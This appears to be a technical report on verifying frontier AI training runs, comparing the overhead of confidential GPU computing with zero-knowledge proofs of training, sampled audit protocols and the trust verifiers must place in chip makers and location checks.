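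Here "41B" means 41 billion weights, and bf16 and FP8 are 16-bit and 8-bit number formats. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It needs less arithmetic per step than full training but almost as many commands, so the fixed overhead of each command takes up a larger share of the time.

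Asad and Grunseid put the overall slowdown from confidential training at 10% to 13%, so a run that would have taken 100 days takes up to 113. That range leaves out their own FP8 result. Confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to a 14.5-second FP8 step, or about 24%, and 1.85 seconds to a 13.95-second bf16 step, or about 13%. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. The FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step even in normal mode, which contradicts their claim that FP8 slows down more because this traffic takes up a larger share of a shorter step. Perhaps the FP8 program issued more small commands and exchanges, but the paper doesn't count them. Until somebody explains the difference, a developer that trains in 8 bits should plan for a slowdown of about 24%.

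The H200 results also suggest that encrypting traffic between GPUs accounts for only part of the slowdown. Hopper GPUs such as the H200 don't encrypt NVLink, yet training all of Gemma's weights still took 22% longer. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell, and they suspect that bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware causes the delay. If much of the slowdown is a fixed delay per operation, a program that uses fewer, larger operations should slow down less. This might be why Asad and Grunseid measured smaller slowdowns with Megatron, a library designed for large training runs. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have run both programs on the same machine.

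Both pairs of researchers have a commercial interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models inside confidential hardware for its customers. Low overhead figures would help either company's business, so it's somewhat reassuring that both pairs published unflattering ones. Verma and Drean ran each training test only once per mode, so a difference of a few points between their results may be due to chance. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and didn't test this. They also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the confidential virtual machine.

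NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a lower figure, a throughput loss of 1% to 7.5% on B300s, but for running a finished model. That task involves no gradients, so these results are of little use for estimating the loss during training.

Confidential mode also makes it harder to find out why a large run is slow, a drawback the table doesn't show. It switches off detailed profiling of GPU programs and makes the usual GPU timers unreliable, because both could leak secrets. Engineers could tune the program with the mode off, but the operations that are slow in confidential mode are not necessarily the ones that are slow without it.

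### Why an earlier study found a 41-fold slowdown

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training steps on four confidential GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as on non-confidential ones. For GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, they took 41.6 times as long, and on eight GPUs training it was 81.8 times slower. If these figures carried over to current hardware, developers would be unlikely to accept attestation for a large run.

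They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, works on its own examples and then averages its gradients with the others. The usual method passes pieces of the gradient around a ring. With $n$ GPUs this takes $2(n-1)$ rounds, and in each round every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If the program splits the gradient into $k$ separate exchanges, each GPU performs

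$$4k(n-1)$$

encryptions and decryptions per training step, each with an authentication tag to create or check. The image classifier ResNet-50 needs 5 exchanges, so four GPUs perform 60 operations each. GPT-2-XL needs 142 exchanges, which makes 1,704.

The first reason for the gap is that Lee and colleagues had to emulate the encryption, because NVIDIA hadn't released drivers that let several GPUs train inside one confidential virtual machine. They ran their own encryption programs on the GPUs instead. For language models, the emulation's times differed from those of a real H100 in confidential mode by only 1.3% on average. But that test used a single GPU, so it couldn't check the traffic between GPUs, which later caused nearly all of the slowdown. On real B200s, encryption reduces the speed of the link between GPUs by less than a fifth.

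The workload was also unusually unfavourable because the GPUs did very little arithmetic for each exchange of data. GPT-2-XL ran at batch size 1, so each GPU processed a single example and then exchanged about 6 gigabytes of gradients.

The standard software settings increased the overhead by sending the gradients in 145 messages of 44 megabytes each. When Lee and colleagues raised the size limit, the program sent 9 messages of 430 megabytes each. Protecting each message added 1.6 times as much overhead as before, but the total overhead of protection fell by 90%. Training GPT-2-XL on four GPUs was then 3.03 times slower than normal, down from 41.6 times.

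A larger batch would reduce the remaining slowdown too. With encryption, a step takes 3.03 times as long as normal, so encryption adds about two normal steps' worth of time. If each GPU processed 32 examples before exchanging gradients, and the arithmetic took 32 times as long, the same encryption would add only about 6%. This estimate is rough because GPUs process a batch more efficiently than single examples.

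The overhead also depends on how the program divides the model among GPUs. When Lee and colleagues split GPT-2-XL's weights across two GPUs instead of copying them to both, the emulated encryption added 21% overhead. Their study gives good reason to avoid running unmodified training software in confidential mode, but it can't be used to predict the overhead of a well-configured run.

They also assumed a stronger attacker than NVIDIA did for Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s. In this mode, the links between GPUs are unencrypted because NVIDIA assumes they are safe. NVIDIA advertises "full 8-GPU performance" for it. A verifier who suspects the server's owner would have to worry about altered gradients on those links.

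### Between servers

A network card normally reads gradients directly from GPU memory and sends them to a card in another server, which writes them into the memory of a GPU there. In the B200 setup, confidential mode blocks this direct transfer. The data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. It therefore passes twice through the encrypted PCIe path, which is limited to about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU.

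Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training over this path, but its cost can be estimated. The figures that follow are arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose several servers each hold a copy of the 41B model, split evenly over eight GPUs, and average their gradients after every step. At 2 bytes per weight the gradients come to 82 gigabytes, or 10.25 per GPU. If $N$ servers form a ring, the exchange takes

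$$t = \frac{2(N-1)}{N} \cdot \frac{10.25}{b}$$

seconds, where $b$ is the speed per GPU in gigabytes per second. A 400 Gb/s network card can move 50 gigabytes per second, and the calculation assumes one card for each GPU.

| Number of servers | Through the CPU, 10 GB/s | Direct, 400 Gb/s card |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Many | 2.1 s | 0.4 s |

Exchanging gradients would add two seconds to a confidential step of 15.8 seconds, or another 13%, and the program could hide part of that delay by sending the first gradients while it calculates the rest. A developer might well accept that. The mixture-of-experts model has about as many weights but needs only 2.4 seconds per step, so the exchange would nearly double its step time. The exchange also tends to take up a larger share of each step as runs grow. A developer can't enlarge the total batch indefinitely, so as it adds servers,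 each one does less arithmetic per step while the amount of gradient data stays the same.

The figure of 10 gigabytes per second may be too high. If the same CPU core has to handle both incoming and outgoing data, the exchange among many servers takes about 4 seconds. Another test in the same paper measured only 3.5 gigabytes per second for copies from CPU to GPU, and at that speed the exchange would take nearly 6 seconds. But Verma and Drean reached 15 gigabytes per second on a B300 by using ordinary memory instead of the "pinned" memory that programmers usually choose for speed, which would cut the exchange to 1.4 seconds.

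Message size could matter more than any of this. A run on 10,000 GPUs needs 1,250 servers. If the program sends gradients in 40-megabyte portions, a ring of that many servers cuts each portion into 32-kilobyte pieces. Asad and Grunseid measured 1.86 gigabytes per second for pieces twice that size, and at that speed the exchange would take 11 seconds. Larger portions would avoid the problem. A tree-shaped exchange might also avoid it, because it needs fewer rounds. However, in the emulation by Lee and colleagues, trees were on average 1.81 times slower than rings because the GPUs in the middle had more to encrypt and decrypt.

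All these estimates assume that a complete copy of the model fits in one server. Developers often split the largest models across several servers, which then also have to exchange intermediate results during the forward and backward passes. A GPU can't continue until it receives those results, so delays in this exchange are harder to overlap with computation.

### Direct transfers and confidential racks

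The likely remedy for the detour is a standard called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol). It lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device, such as a GPU or network card, to its trusted area. The device can then read and write the machine's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the traffic on the link. If the GPU and the network card both support TDISP, they can transfer data directly to each other again. The verifier would presumably also have to check the network card's identity and firmware.

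TDISP wasn't available on the machines in these tests. Asad and Grunseid write that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their setup, and Verma and Drean mention the Linux kernel as one place where support was missing. So the developer can't fix the detour just by changing its training program.

A larger trusted area would also help, because fewer exchanges would have to leave it. On Blackwell servers, confidential mode covers at most eight GPUs. NVIDIA also sells Blackwell in racks that join 72 GPUs over NVLink, and says they run many of today's largest AI deployments. But the racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and an NVIDIA comparison lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. Since the GPU's evidence depends on a protected CPU, a developer training on these racks can't produce the attested record described in earlier sections.

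The next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, is designed to remove that obstacle. It combines 72 GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, which support confidential computing, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one security domain. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production and promises "near-native performance", but gives no training figures. If the design works as described, gradients can travel among all 72 GPUs over encrypted NVLink without passing through a CPU, and a model too large for eight GPUs could stay inside one security domain.

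A run on 10,000 GPUs would still need 139 of these racks. Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second (200 gigabytes per second) of network bandwidth, so a detour at 10 gigabytes per second would leave 95% of that bandwidth unused. NVIDIA also offers network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. That would remove the bottleneck only if confidential GPUs can send their data directly to the network hardware, and there seem to be no published measurements of them doing so.

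### The largest run so far, and the missing measurement

The largest confidential training runs with published timings used eight GPUs in one server. The largest model among them was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, which Verma and Drean fine-tuned. They also mention measuring post-training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger model, on several Hopper GPUs, but give no timings. A 10,000-GPU run would use 1,250 times as many GPUs as the largest run in the table.

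An independent laboratory could supply the missing evidence on scaling by training the same model on 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128 servers, with confidential mode on and off, and reporting how long each step takes and how much of that time the GPUs spend waiting for the network. If the slowdown levels off after the first few servers, it would be reasonable to extrapolate to thousands. If it keeps growing as servers are added, the figures for one server are of little use for planning a frontier run.

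The test should use the kind of job that frontier developers run, probably a mixture-of-experts model in 8-bit arithmetic that is too big for one server. Every CPU, GPU and network card in the trusted area should attest, because a developer can make the run faster by leaving some links unprotected. The test should also last long enough for some hardware to fail, because after each failure the replacement server has to start a new confidential virtual machine, attest and reload its weights while the other servers wait. With 1,250 servers, that could happen often.

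## What proving a training run costs and how far it has scaled

Confidential mode made training on one server take 11% to 48% longer. Proving a training step takes roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself in the fastest published systems, and hundreds of thousands of times as long in others. The largest model in a published proof of training appears to have 13 billion weights, and that proof covered a single fine-tuning step in which nearly all the weights stayed fixed.

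### From a thousand weights to 13 billion

Balan and colleagues found few papers on proofs of training when they surveyed the field in March 2025. In 2023, Garg and colleagues had started with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and Sun and colleagues had published zkDL, which proves the training of a small neural network. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) and tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier. In 2026, VeriLoRA became the first to reach language models with billions of weights. Its timings appear in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a 2026 review by Xia, Xu and Wang, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA.

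| System | What it proved | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | A complete training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus 62 minutes for commitments |
| zkDL (2023) | Every step, in groups of up to 1,024 | Fully connected network, 10 million weights | Under a second per step on one NVIDIA A100 |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | A run with added privacy noise | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | 100 hours |
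| ZKAudit (2024) | Individual training steps | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes per step |
| Kaizen (2024) | Every step, in a single proof | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Language model, 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds on one A100 with 80 GB |

All rows except the last give older results, from before 2025. The figures for Confidential-DPproof and ZKAudit come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues, who also reran the program by Garg and colleagues on their own server. The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the times show the rough scale of the work but can't be used to rank the systems.

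Xia and colleagues list another system for LoRA fine-tuning, VFT, which proves a step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four large GPUs. This is several times faster than VeriLoRA, but VFT's developers did not report the size of the model, so it's hard to say how much of an improvement it is. VFT can also fold the proofs of many steps into one certificate.

### Two proofs for ten million weights

zkDL and Kaizen both handle networks with about 10 million weights, yet Kaizen takes about a thousand times as long per step. The networks themselves explain little of this. VGG-11 slides small grids of weights across an image, so it uses many weights repeatedly, whereas zkDL's network uses each weight once per example. If the images are 32 by 32 pixels, VGG-11 needs about 150 million multiplications per image in the forward pass, and zkDL's network needs about 10 million. But Kaizen's batch had 16 examples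 and zkDL's had 64, so by this rough count Kaizen's step involved only about four times as much arithmetic.

A bigger reason is that zkDL proves many operations at once. Its network uses an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can't be written as additions and multiplications. The prover therefore commits to the size and sign of every number that enters a ReLU. These commitments fix the values on both sides of each layer, so the prover no longer has to work through the layers and steps in order. It can take matrix products $Z_i = X_i Y_i$ from different layers and steps, multiply each by a random number $r_i$ from the verifier, and prove a single equation:

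$$\sum_i r_i Z_i = \sum_i r_i X_i Y_i$$

If even one product is false, the two sides almost certainly differ.

With a batch of 64 examples, zkDL took 49 seconds per step when it proved the operations one after another. Grouping the operations within each step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and grouping 16 steps together cut it to 0.84 seconds. The prover does about the same amount of arithmetic in each case, but a GPU completes a few large tasks faster than many small ones. Larger groups did not reduce proving time further because the GPU ran out of memory.

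Kaizen gives the prover extra work so that the verifier has less to do. Each new proof shows that the latest training step was correct and that the proof of all the earlier steps was valid. This technique, called recursion, requires the prover to turn the checking of the earlier proof into equations and prove those as well. Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed a version that is 24 times faster than general-purpose recursion. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and the verifier checks it in 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of training steps.

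zkDL's proofs keep growing with the run. In groups of 1,024 steps, the verifier spends 0.19 seconds on each step and receives 8.7 kilobytes of commitments for it. After a million steps, that would come to 53 hours of checking and 8.7 gigabytes of commitments. A regulator could probably accept this for an important run, so Kaizen's very short check may not be worth its cost to the prover when only one or two parties need convincing.

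zkDL's speed may not carry over to language models, however. Its design assumes that ReLU is the only operation that resists translation into additions and multiplications, while language models also need exponentials, divisions and square roots.

### Where the work goes

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving takes so much longer than training. One is that GPUs train quickly because they have special units for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but the numbers in a proof can be 256 bits long, and until very recently provers did not use those units.

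The prover must also account for every intermediate value, including all the gradients. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. In tests by Xia and colleagues, a 13-billion-weight fine-tuning job ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU.

VeriLoRA takes another 156 to 554 seconds to commit to a model's weights, depending on the model's size. In LoRA fine-tuning the prover does this once, because the original weights never change. In full training every weight changes at every step, so the prover would have to commit to them all again each time. For the 13-billion-weight model, this would probably take longer than the 250 seconds VeriLoRA now takes to prove a step. The proof would also have to cover the gradient of every weight, which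 LoRA avoids. Proving a full training step at the same size would therefore take more than 250 seconds, perhaps much more.

Faster hardware would speed up proving, but by less than the headline figures, because many of the chip designs that Xia and colleagues review accelerate a single operation. If that operation takes 60% of the proving time and becomes ten times faster, the whole proof becomes only about twice as fast. Xia and colleagues found that only three of the twenty designs had been tried on a machine learning model, and all three trials used image classifiers.

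Proofs of a finished model's output may be improving faster than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues cite a blog post in which a company claims to prove the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens per second on one H100. Nobody has independently reviewed that claim, and it doesn't cover training.

### A million steps

At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a million steps would take one A100 about 7.9 years:

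$$10^6 \times 250\ \text{s} = 2.5 \times 10^8\ \text{s}$$

The developer could shorten this by saving the weights from every step and proving many steps at the same time. A thousand A100s would finish in under three days. But one A100 can train each step in about a quarter of a second, so to keep up with training, the prover would still need a thousand GPUs for every GPU that trains. A developer that trains on 10,000 GPUs would need 10 million more, and a $100 million run would cost another $100 billion to prove.

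Baker and colleagues estimate a much higher overhead, about 500,000 times the work of training. At that ratio, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion. In their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite this estimate and accept it as fair for existing systems, which translate the whole computation into finite-field arithmetic and prove all of it.

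Kaizen's timing provides a rough check on that estimate. Its training step involves about 15 billion arithmetic operations by the count above, which a GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would finish in 1.5 milliseconds. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove the step, which is 600,000 times as long. The same calculation for zkDL gives a ratio of about 2,000. An overhead of 500,000 times is therefore realistic for a system like Kaizen but probably too pessimistic for one that uses GPUs efficiently. Even at a ratio of 1,000, proving every step of a frontier run would be impractical.

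### Proving a sample of the steps

A developer can save most of this work by proving only steps that the verifier picks at random. Two early systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, already did this for selected iterations, according to Balan and colleagues. The earlier section on combinations sketched such a design for large runs, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have worked out a detailed version for pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training a language model. They base their estimates on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. Their protocol has four parts:

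1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a precise description of one training step. The description itself stays secret.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes.
3. Devices that belong to the auditor tap the cables between servers and hash the traffic. Otherwise the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.
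4. The auditor picks a step. The developer loads the weights from that step, repeats it, and proves that randomly chosen numbers match the published hashes and follow from the declared operations.

The developer has to keep a copy of the weights from each step for this. One copy takes up 810 gigabytes, so storing the last 100 copies takes 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large cluster. To answer questions about older steps, the developer would have to restart from a saved checkpoint and reproduce the training exactly.

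Unlike the systems in the table, this one would prove the floating-point calculations that the GPUs performed. The model would not have to be trained in integers, but each multiplication and addition would take about 90 equations. Rounding also rules out Freivalds' check, so the proof normally recalculates 4,605 individual entries of each matrix product instead.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training would cost the developer 2% to 10% more. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order so that the developer can repeat a step exactly. In their tests on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s, the fixed order slowed training by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. The rest of the increase is an estimate for hashing software that nobody has optimised yet.

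If these figures held for a frontier run, the protocol would slow training less than confidential mode does. But the measurement didn't cover a common way of dividing large models, in which the GPUs in a server split each layer's matrices between them and combine the results. The available methods of combining results in a fixed order lost 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that custom software could avoid the loss and that the effect on total training time may be small, but they haven't built the software.

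### Seven hours for one step

The proof for one full step would contain about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove a million equations per second, so 1,024 GPUs can prove about a billion:

$$\frac{2.6 \times 10^{13}}{10^9\ \text{per second}} = 26{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 7.2\ \text{hours}$$

At $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $14,000. The work divides easily among GPUs, so 16,384 of them could finish in under half an hour for the same price.

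The auditor would check only a few complete steps and many smaller parts that are cheaper to check. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 checks of a single operation (about $12 each), 500 of one layer's forward or backward pass, 100 of six consecutive layers, and 10 of a complete step. Together these would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million training budget.

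These are calculations for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a million equations per second may be optimistic, and that each multiplication and addition could take 50 to 150 equations.

Batch size could matter much more. Their count assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, whereas a large run can use millions of tokens per step. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum of one product per token in the batch, so recalculating it takes longer as the batch grows. With 4 million tokens, the same formula gives about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ equations, and the proof would take 17 days on 1,024 GPUs instead of seven hours. The auditor could check only one 2,048-token piece of the batch, but that would leave nearly all of the step unchecked.

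### What 4,605 samples miss

Suppose a developer has altered a fraction $f$ of the entries in a matrix and the auditor checks $k$ of them at random. The chance that the auditor misses every altered entry is

$$(1-f)^k$$

With 4,605 samples, a developer who altered 1% of the entries would escape with a probability of about $10^{-20}$, which is effectively never. A developer who altered 0.1% would escape about 1% of the time. For an alteration of 0.01%, the result is

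$$0.9999^{4605} \approx 0.63$$

so the auditor would miss it 63% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take about 46,000 samples and make the proof up to ten times as long.

In a layer's output of 2,048 by 16,384 numbers, 0.01% is still more than 3,000 numbers. It is unclear whether a developer could do anything useful by altering so few, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest exploitable change as an open question. Altering that many at every step would be risky, because ten full-step checks would miss it only about 1% of the time. But if the developer altered only 100 of the 100,000 steps, the ten full-step checks would have a 99% chance of including none of them. The partial checks might include an altered step, but each would cover only a small part of it.

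The protocol is much better suited to claims about the total amount of training. Suppose the developer trained on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared. A random check of a batch then has a $1/\alpha$ chance of landing on declared data, so $Q$ checks expose the developer with probability

$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Catching an excess 99% of the time takes two checks if the excess is tenfold, seven if it is twofold, and 49 if it is 10%. The network taps would also reveal undeclared steps, because the servers have to exchange gradients at each one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a declared compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000. A regulator that only needs to know whether a run crossed a threshold could therefore need far fewer proofs than one looking for a backdoor.

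### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen problems to solve before the protocol can work. They consider proving backpropagation (the backward pass) the riskiest. zkDL and Kaizen have proved backpropagation for 10 million weights, but nobody has done it for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. If that is impossible in practice, the protocol would need a redesign.

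A language model uses attention to relate the tokens in a text to one another. To repeat this operation exactly, the GPU has to add numbers in a fixed order, which makes the backward pass of attention take 23% to 82% longer. The slowdown grows with the length of the text. The target is a slowdown of less than 5%.

The network taps need development too. They would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. The auditor would also need to match the bytes on each cable to particular numbers in the calculation, and NVIDIA's communication software arranges those bytes differently depending on its settings. The taps can't capture data sent between GPUs in the same server over NVLink, so some of the computation would have no independent record.

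Hardware faults are another difficulty. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would then contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors, and an honest developer's proof would fail if the auditor checked one. The auditor would therefore have to tolerate some failures, and a dishonest developer could blame failed checks on hardware faults.

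Two of the problems concern the kinds of training that matter most for current models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation depends on which experts the model chooses for each token, so the proof also has to cover those choices. In reinforcement learning, the developer would have to prove that the model itself produced the attempts it learns from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can mark, such as mathematics and programming. Training across several data centres is also a problem, because different organisations may control the links between them.

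They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029, and estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years. Software and network devices should be faster to develop than new chips. But the 36-month estimate depends on progress on several hard problems at once, and it covers only the dense models and the single phase of training that the protocol was designed for. It would be reasonable to plan for a longer wait.

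### Proving a model's score instead

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, proves only the loss that the finished weights achieve on an auditor's text, which avoids the computation needed to prove training steps.

Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds on one A100 for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes about half an hour at that size, but the trainer has to do it only once per model. Proving time grows more slowly than model size, and a model with 104 times as many weights took only 8.3 times as long to prove.

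Liang and colleagues arrived at 131 seconds by timing the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and adding up the times. They estimated some of those times from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof may take longer, and sharing a GPU could make it much slower. They saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other people's programs were running on the same machine.

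Liang and colleagues compare these times with Kaizen's 15 minutes per step and conclude that their system certifies the outcome of training more efficiently. That is true if the auditor only needs to know the loss. But zkLLMPoT skips the backward pass and the optimizer update, which account for much of Kaizen's proving time, so the comparison doesn't show that training itself can now be proved faster.

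The loss can't show how the developer trained the model, because many different training runs lead to the same loss. In one published experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A developer could prove that its own model reaches 0.99 and say that it trained on licensed journals, but the proof would be equally valid if the developer had reached that loss by training on stolen patient records. The proof also doesn't show how much computation the training used.

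zkLLMPoT can provide only weak evidence about training data, by testing for memorisation. The auditor picks a document, and an unusually low loss on it suggests that the model was trained on it. But the training data may have contained only a close copy or a long quotation from it. A high loss is even weaker evidence that the document was absent, because models don't memorise all their training data.

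## How much each approach relies on chip makers

Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the companies that made the chips. A developer who steals one processor's key can lie only about that processor, whereas a company with a root key can issue certificates for chips that don't exist. NVIDIA and Intel could together certify an imaginary data centre with 100,000 GPUs, and its reports would pass every signature check.

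### What the verifier has to believe

| Belief about the maker | What an outsider can test today |
|---|---|
| It created each chip's key safely, kept no copy, and built the chip so that nobody can read the key | Partly. Researchers can attack chips they buy, but can't see whether the factory kept copies |
| The firmware behind an approved hash does what the maker claims and nothing else | Partly. Anyone can examine firmware whose source code is public, but much of NVIDIA's is closed |
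| Nobody uses its signing keys to approve false chips or harmful firmware | No, unless an example turns up |
| Its online services give correct reference values and a complete list of revoked keys | Partly. Verifiers can save the answers and compare them with one another, but can't spot a stolen key that the maker has kept off the list |
| No government has secretly ordered it to change any of this | No |

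How much these beliefs matter depends on who is checking whom. If an American developer trains on American chips and China is the verifier, China has to consider that the chip maker might help the developer lie. If a Chinese developer trains on American chips and the United States is the verifier, the developer has more to fear, because the chip maker could help the US government spy on the run or stop it.

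### Mistakes by AMD and Intel

Chip makers can also fail a verifier by accident. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes it as an insecure hash in the signature check. A processor should accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it. AMD signs a hash of the file, so anyone who can make a second file with the same hash can reuse the signature. AMD had computed the hash with CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can easily make two files with the same hash, and Google's researchers found that AMD had used an example key printed in a public standard.

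An administrator could therefore load their own microcode underneath a virtual machine that AMD's SEV-SNP was supposed to protect. In Google's demonstration, the processor's random number instruction always returned 4. AMD issued updates, and a verifier can now refuse machines that lack them. But the mistake had gone unnoticed through several generations of processors, and until Google reported it, a verifier had no reason to reject reports from those processors.

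In March 2026 a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a line of cheap Intel PC processors. The key is in the chip's fuses, so no update can replace it. These processors don't run AI training, but the case shows that a key can be extracted years after its maker designed the chip to hide it.

### The H20 dispute

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links the Chinese concerns to American bills on tracking exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches, and argued that both are bad ideas for GPUs.

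The regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence, and China has a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the American decision to sell China the more powerful H200 did not seem to be changing that policy. However, while so much of its firmware is closed, NVIDIA can't disprove the charge, and nobody outside the company can rule it out, including a verifier who doubts it.

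### Location checks in exported chips

The bills that worried China aim to stop chip smuggling. The usual proposal for locating a chip is a timed ping. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed a researcher whose team had compared five kinds of location check. Only pings and physical inspections met the team's standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

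Like attestation, a ping relies on a key inside the chip. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls that key "unextractable", but GeoComply sells location checks and so has a commercial interest in the claim. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. They propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100% of GPUs.

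Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass.

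The chip industry's main objection to tracking requirements, that they may be infeasible, has weakened. In March 2026 its trade association called a bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who sponsors the bill said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

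Transformer points out that a ping needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids both. The version a congressman offered in June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a hardware change, but it doesn't ban either. The department could also add "enhanced" mechanisms later. According to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version directed the department to assess mechanisms that check a chip's workload or disable the chip.

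A rival state would have difficulty trusting exported chips if the US government had openly ordered chip makers to add a function to them. The June version exempts chips inside the United States, so the rival can't reassure itself that Americans run the same risk. A location check doesn't make a chip's reports about training less accurate, but both depend on the maker's keys and firmware, so a government that distrusts one will probably distrust the other.

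Whether China trusts American chips may soon matter less, because it may have few new ones. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has stopped selling the H200 to China, and a companion bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. If Chinese developers train on Chinese chips, an American verifier will have to decide whether to trust a signature from Huawei.

### Ways to rely less on one maker

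The quickest remedy is a public log of every firmware build that the maker signs. If verifiers refuse any build that isn't in the log, a government can't secretly order a special version for one customer, because the maker would have to publish it. Apple already keeps such a log for its AI servers, but Unmitigated Risk reports that few hardware vendors publish their measurements. A log needs no new chips and should cost very little compared with a training run. But it doesn't protect against a chip that misreports which firmware it loaded.

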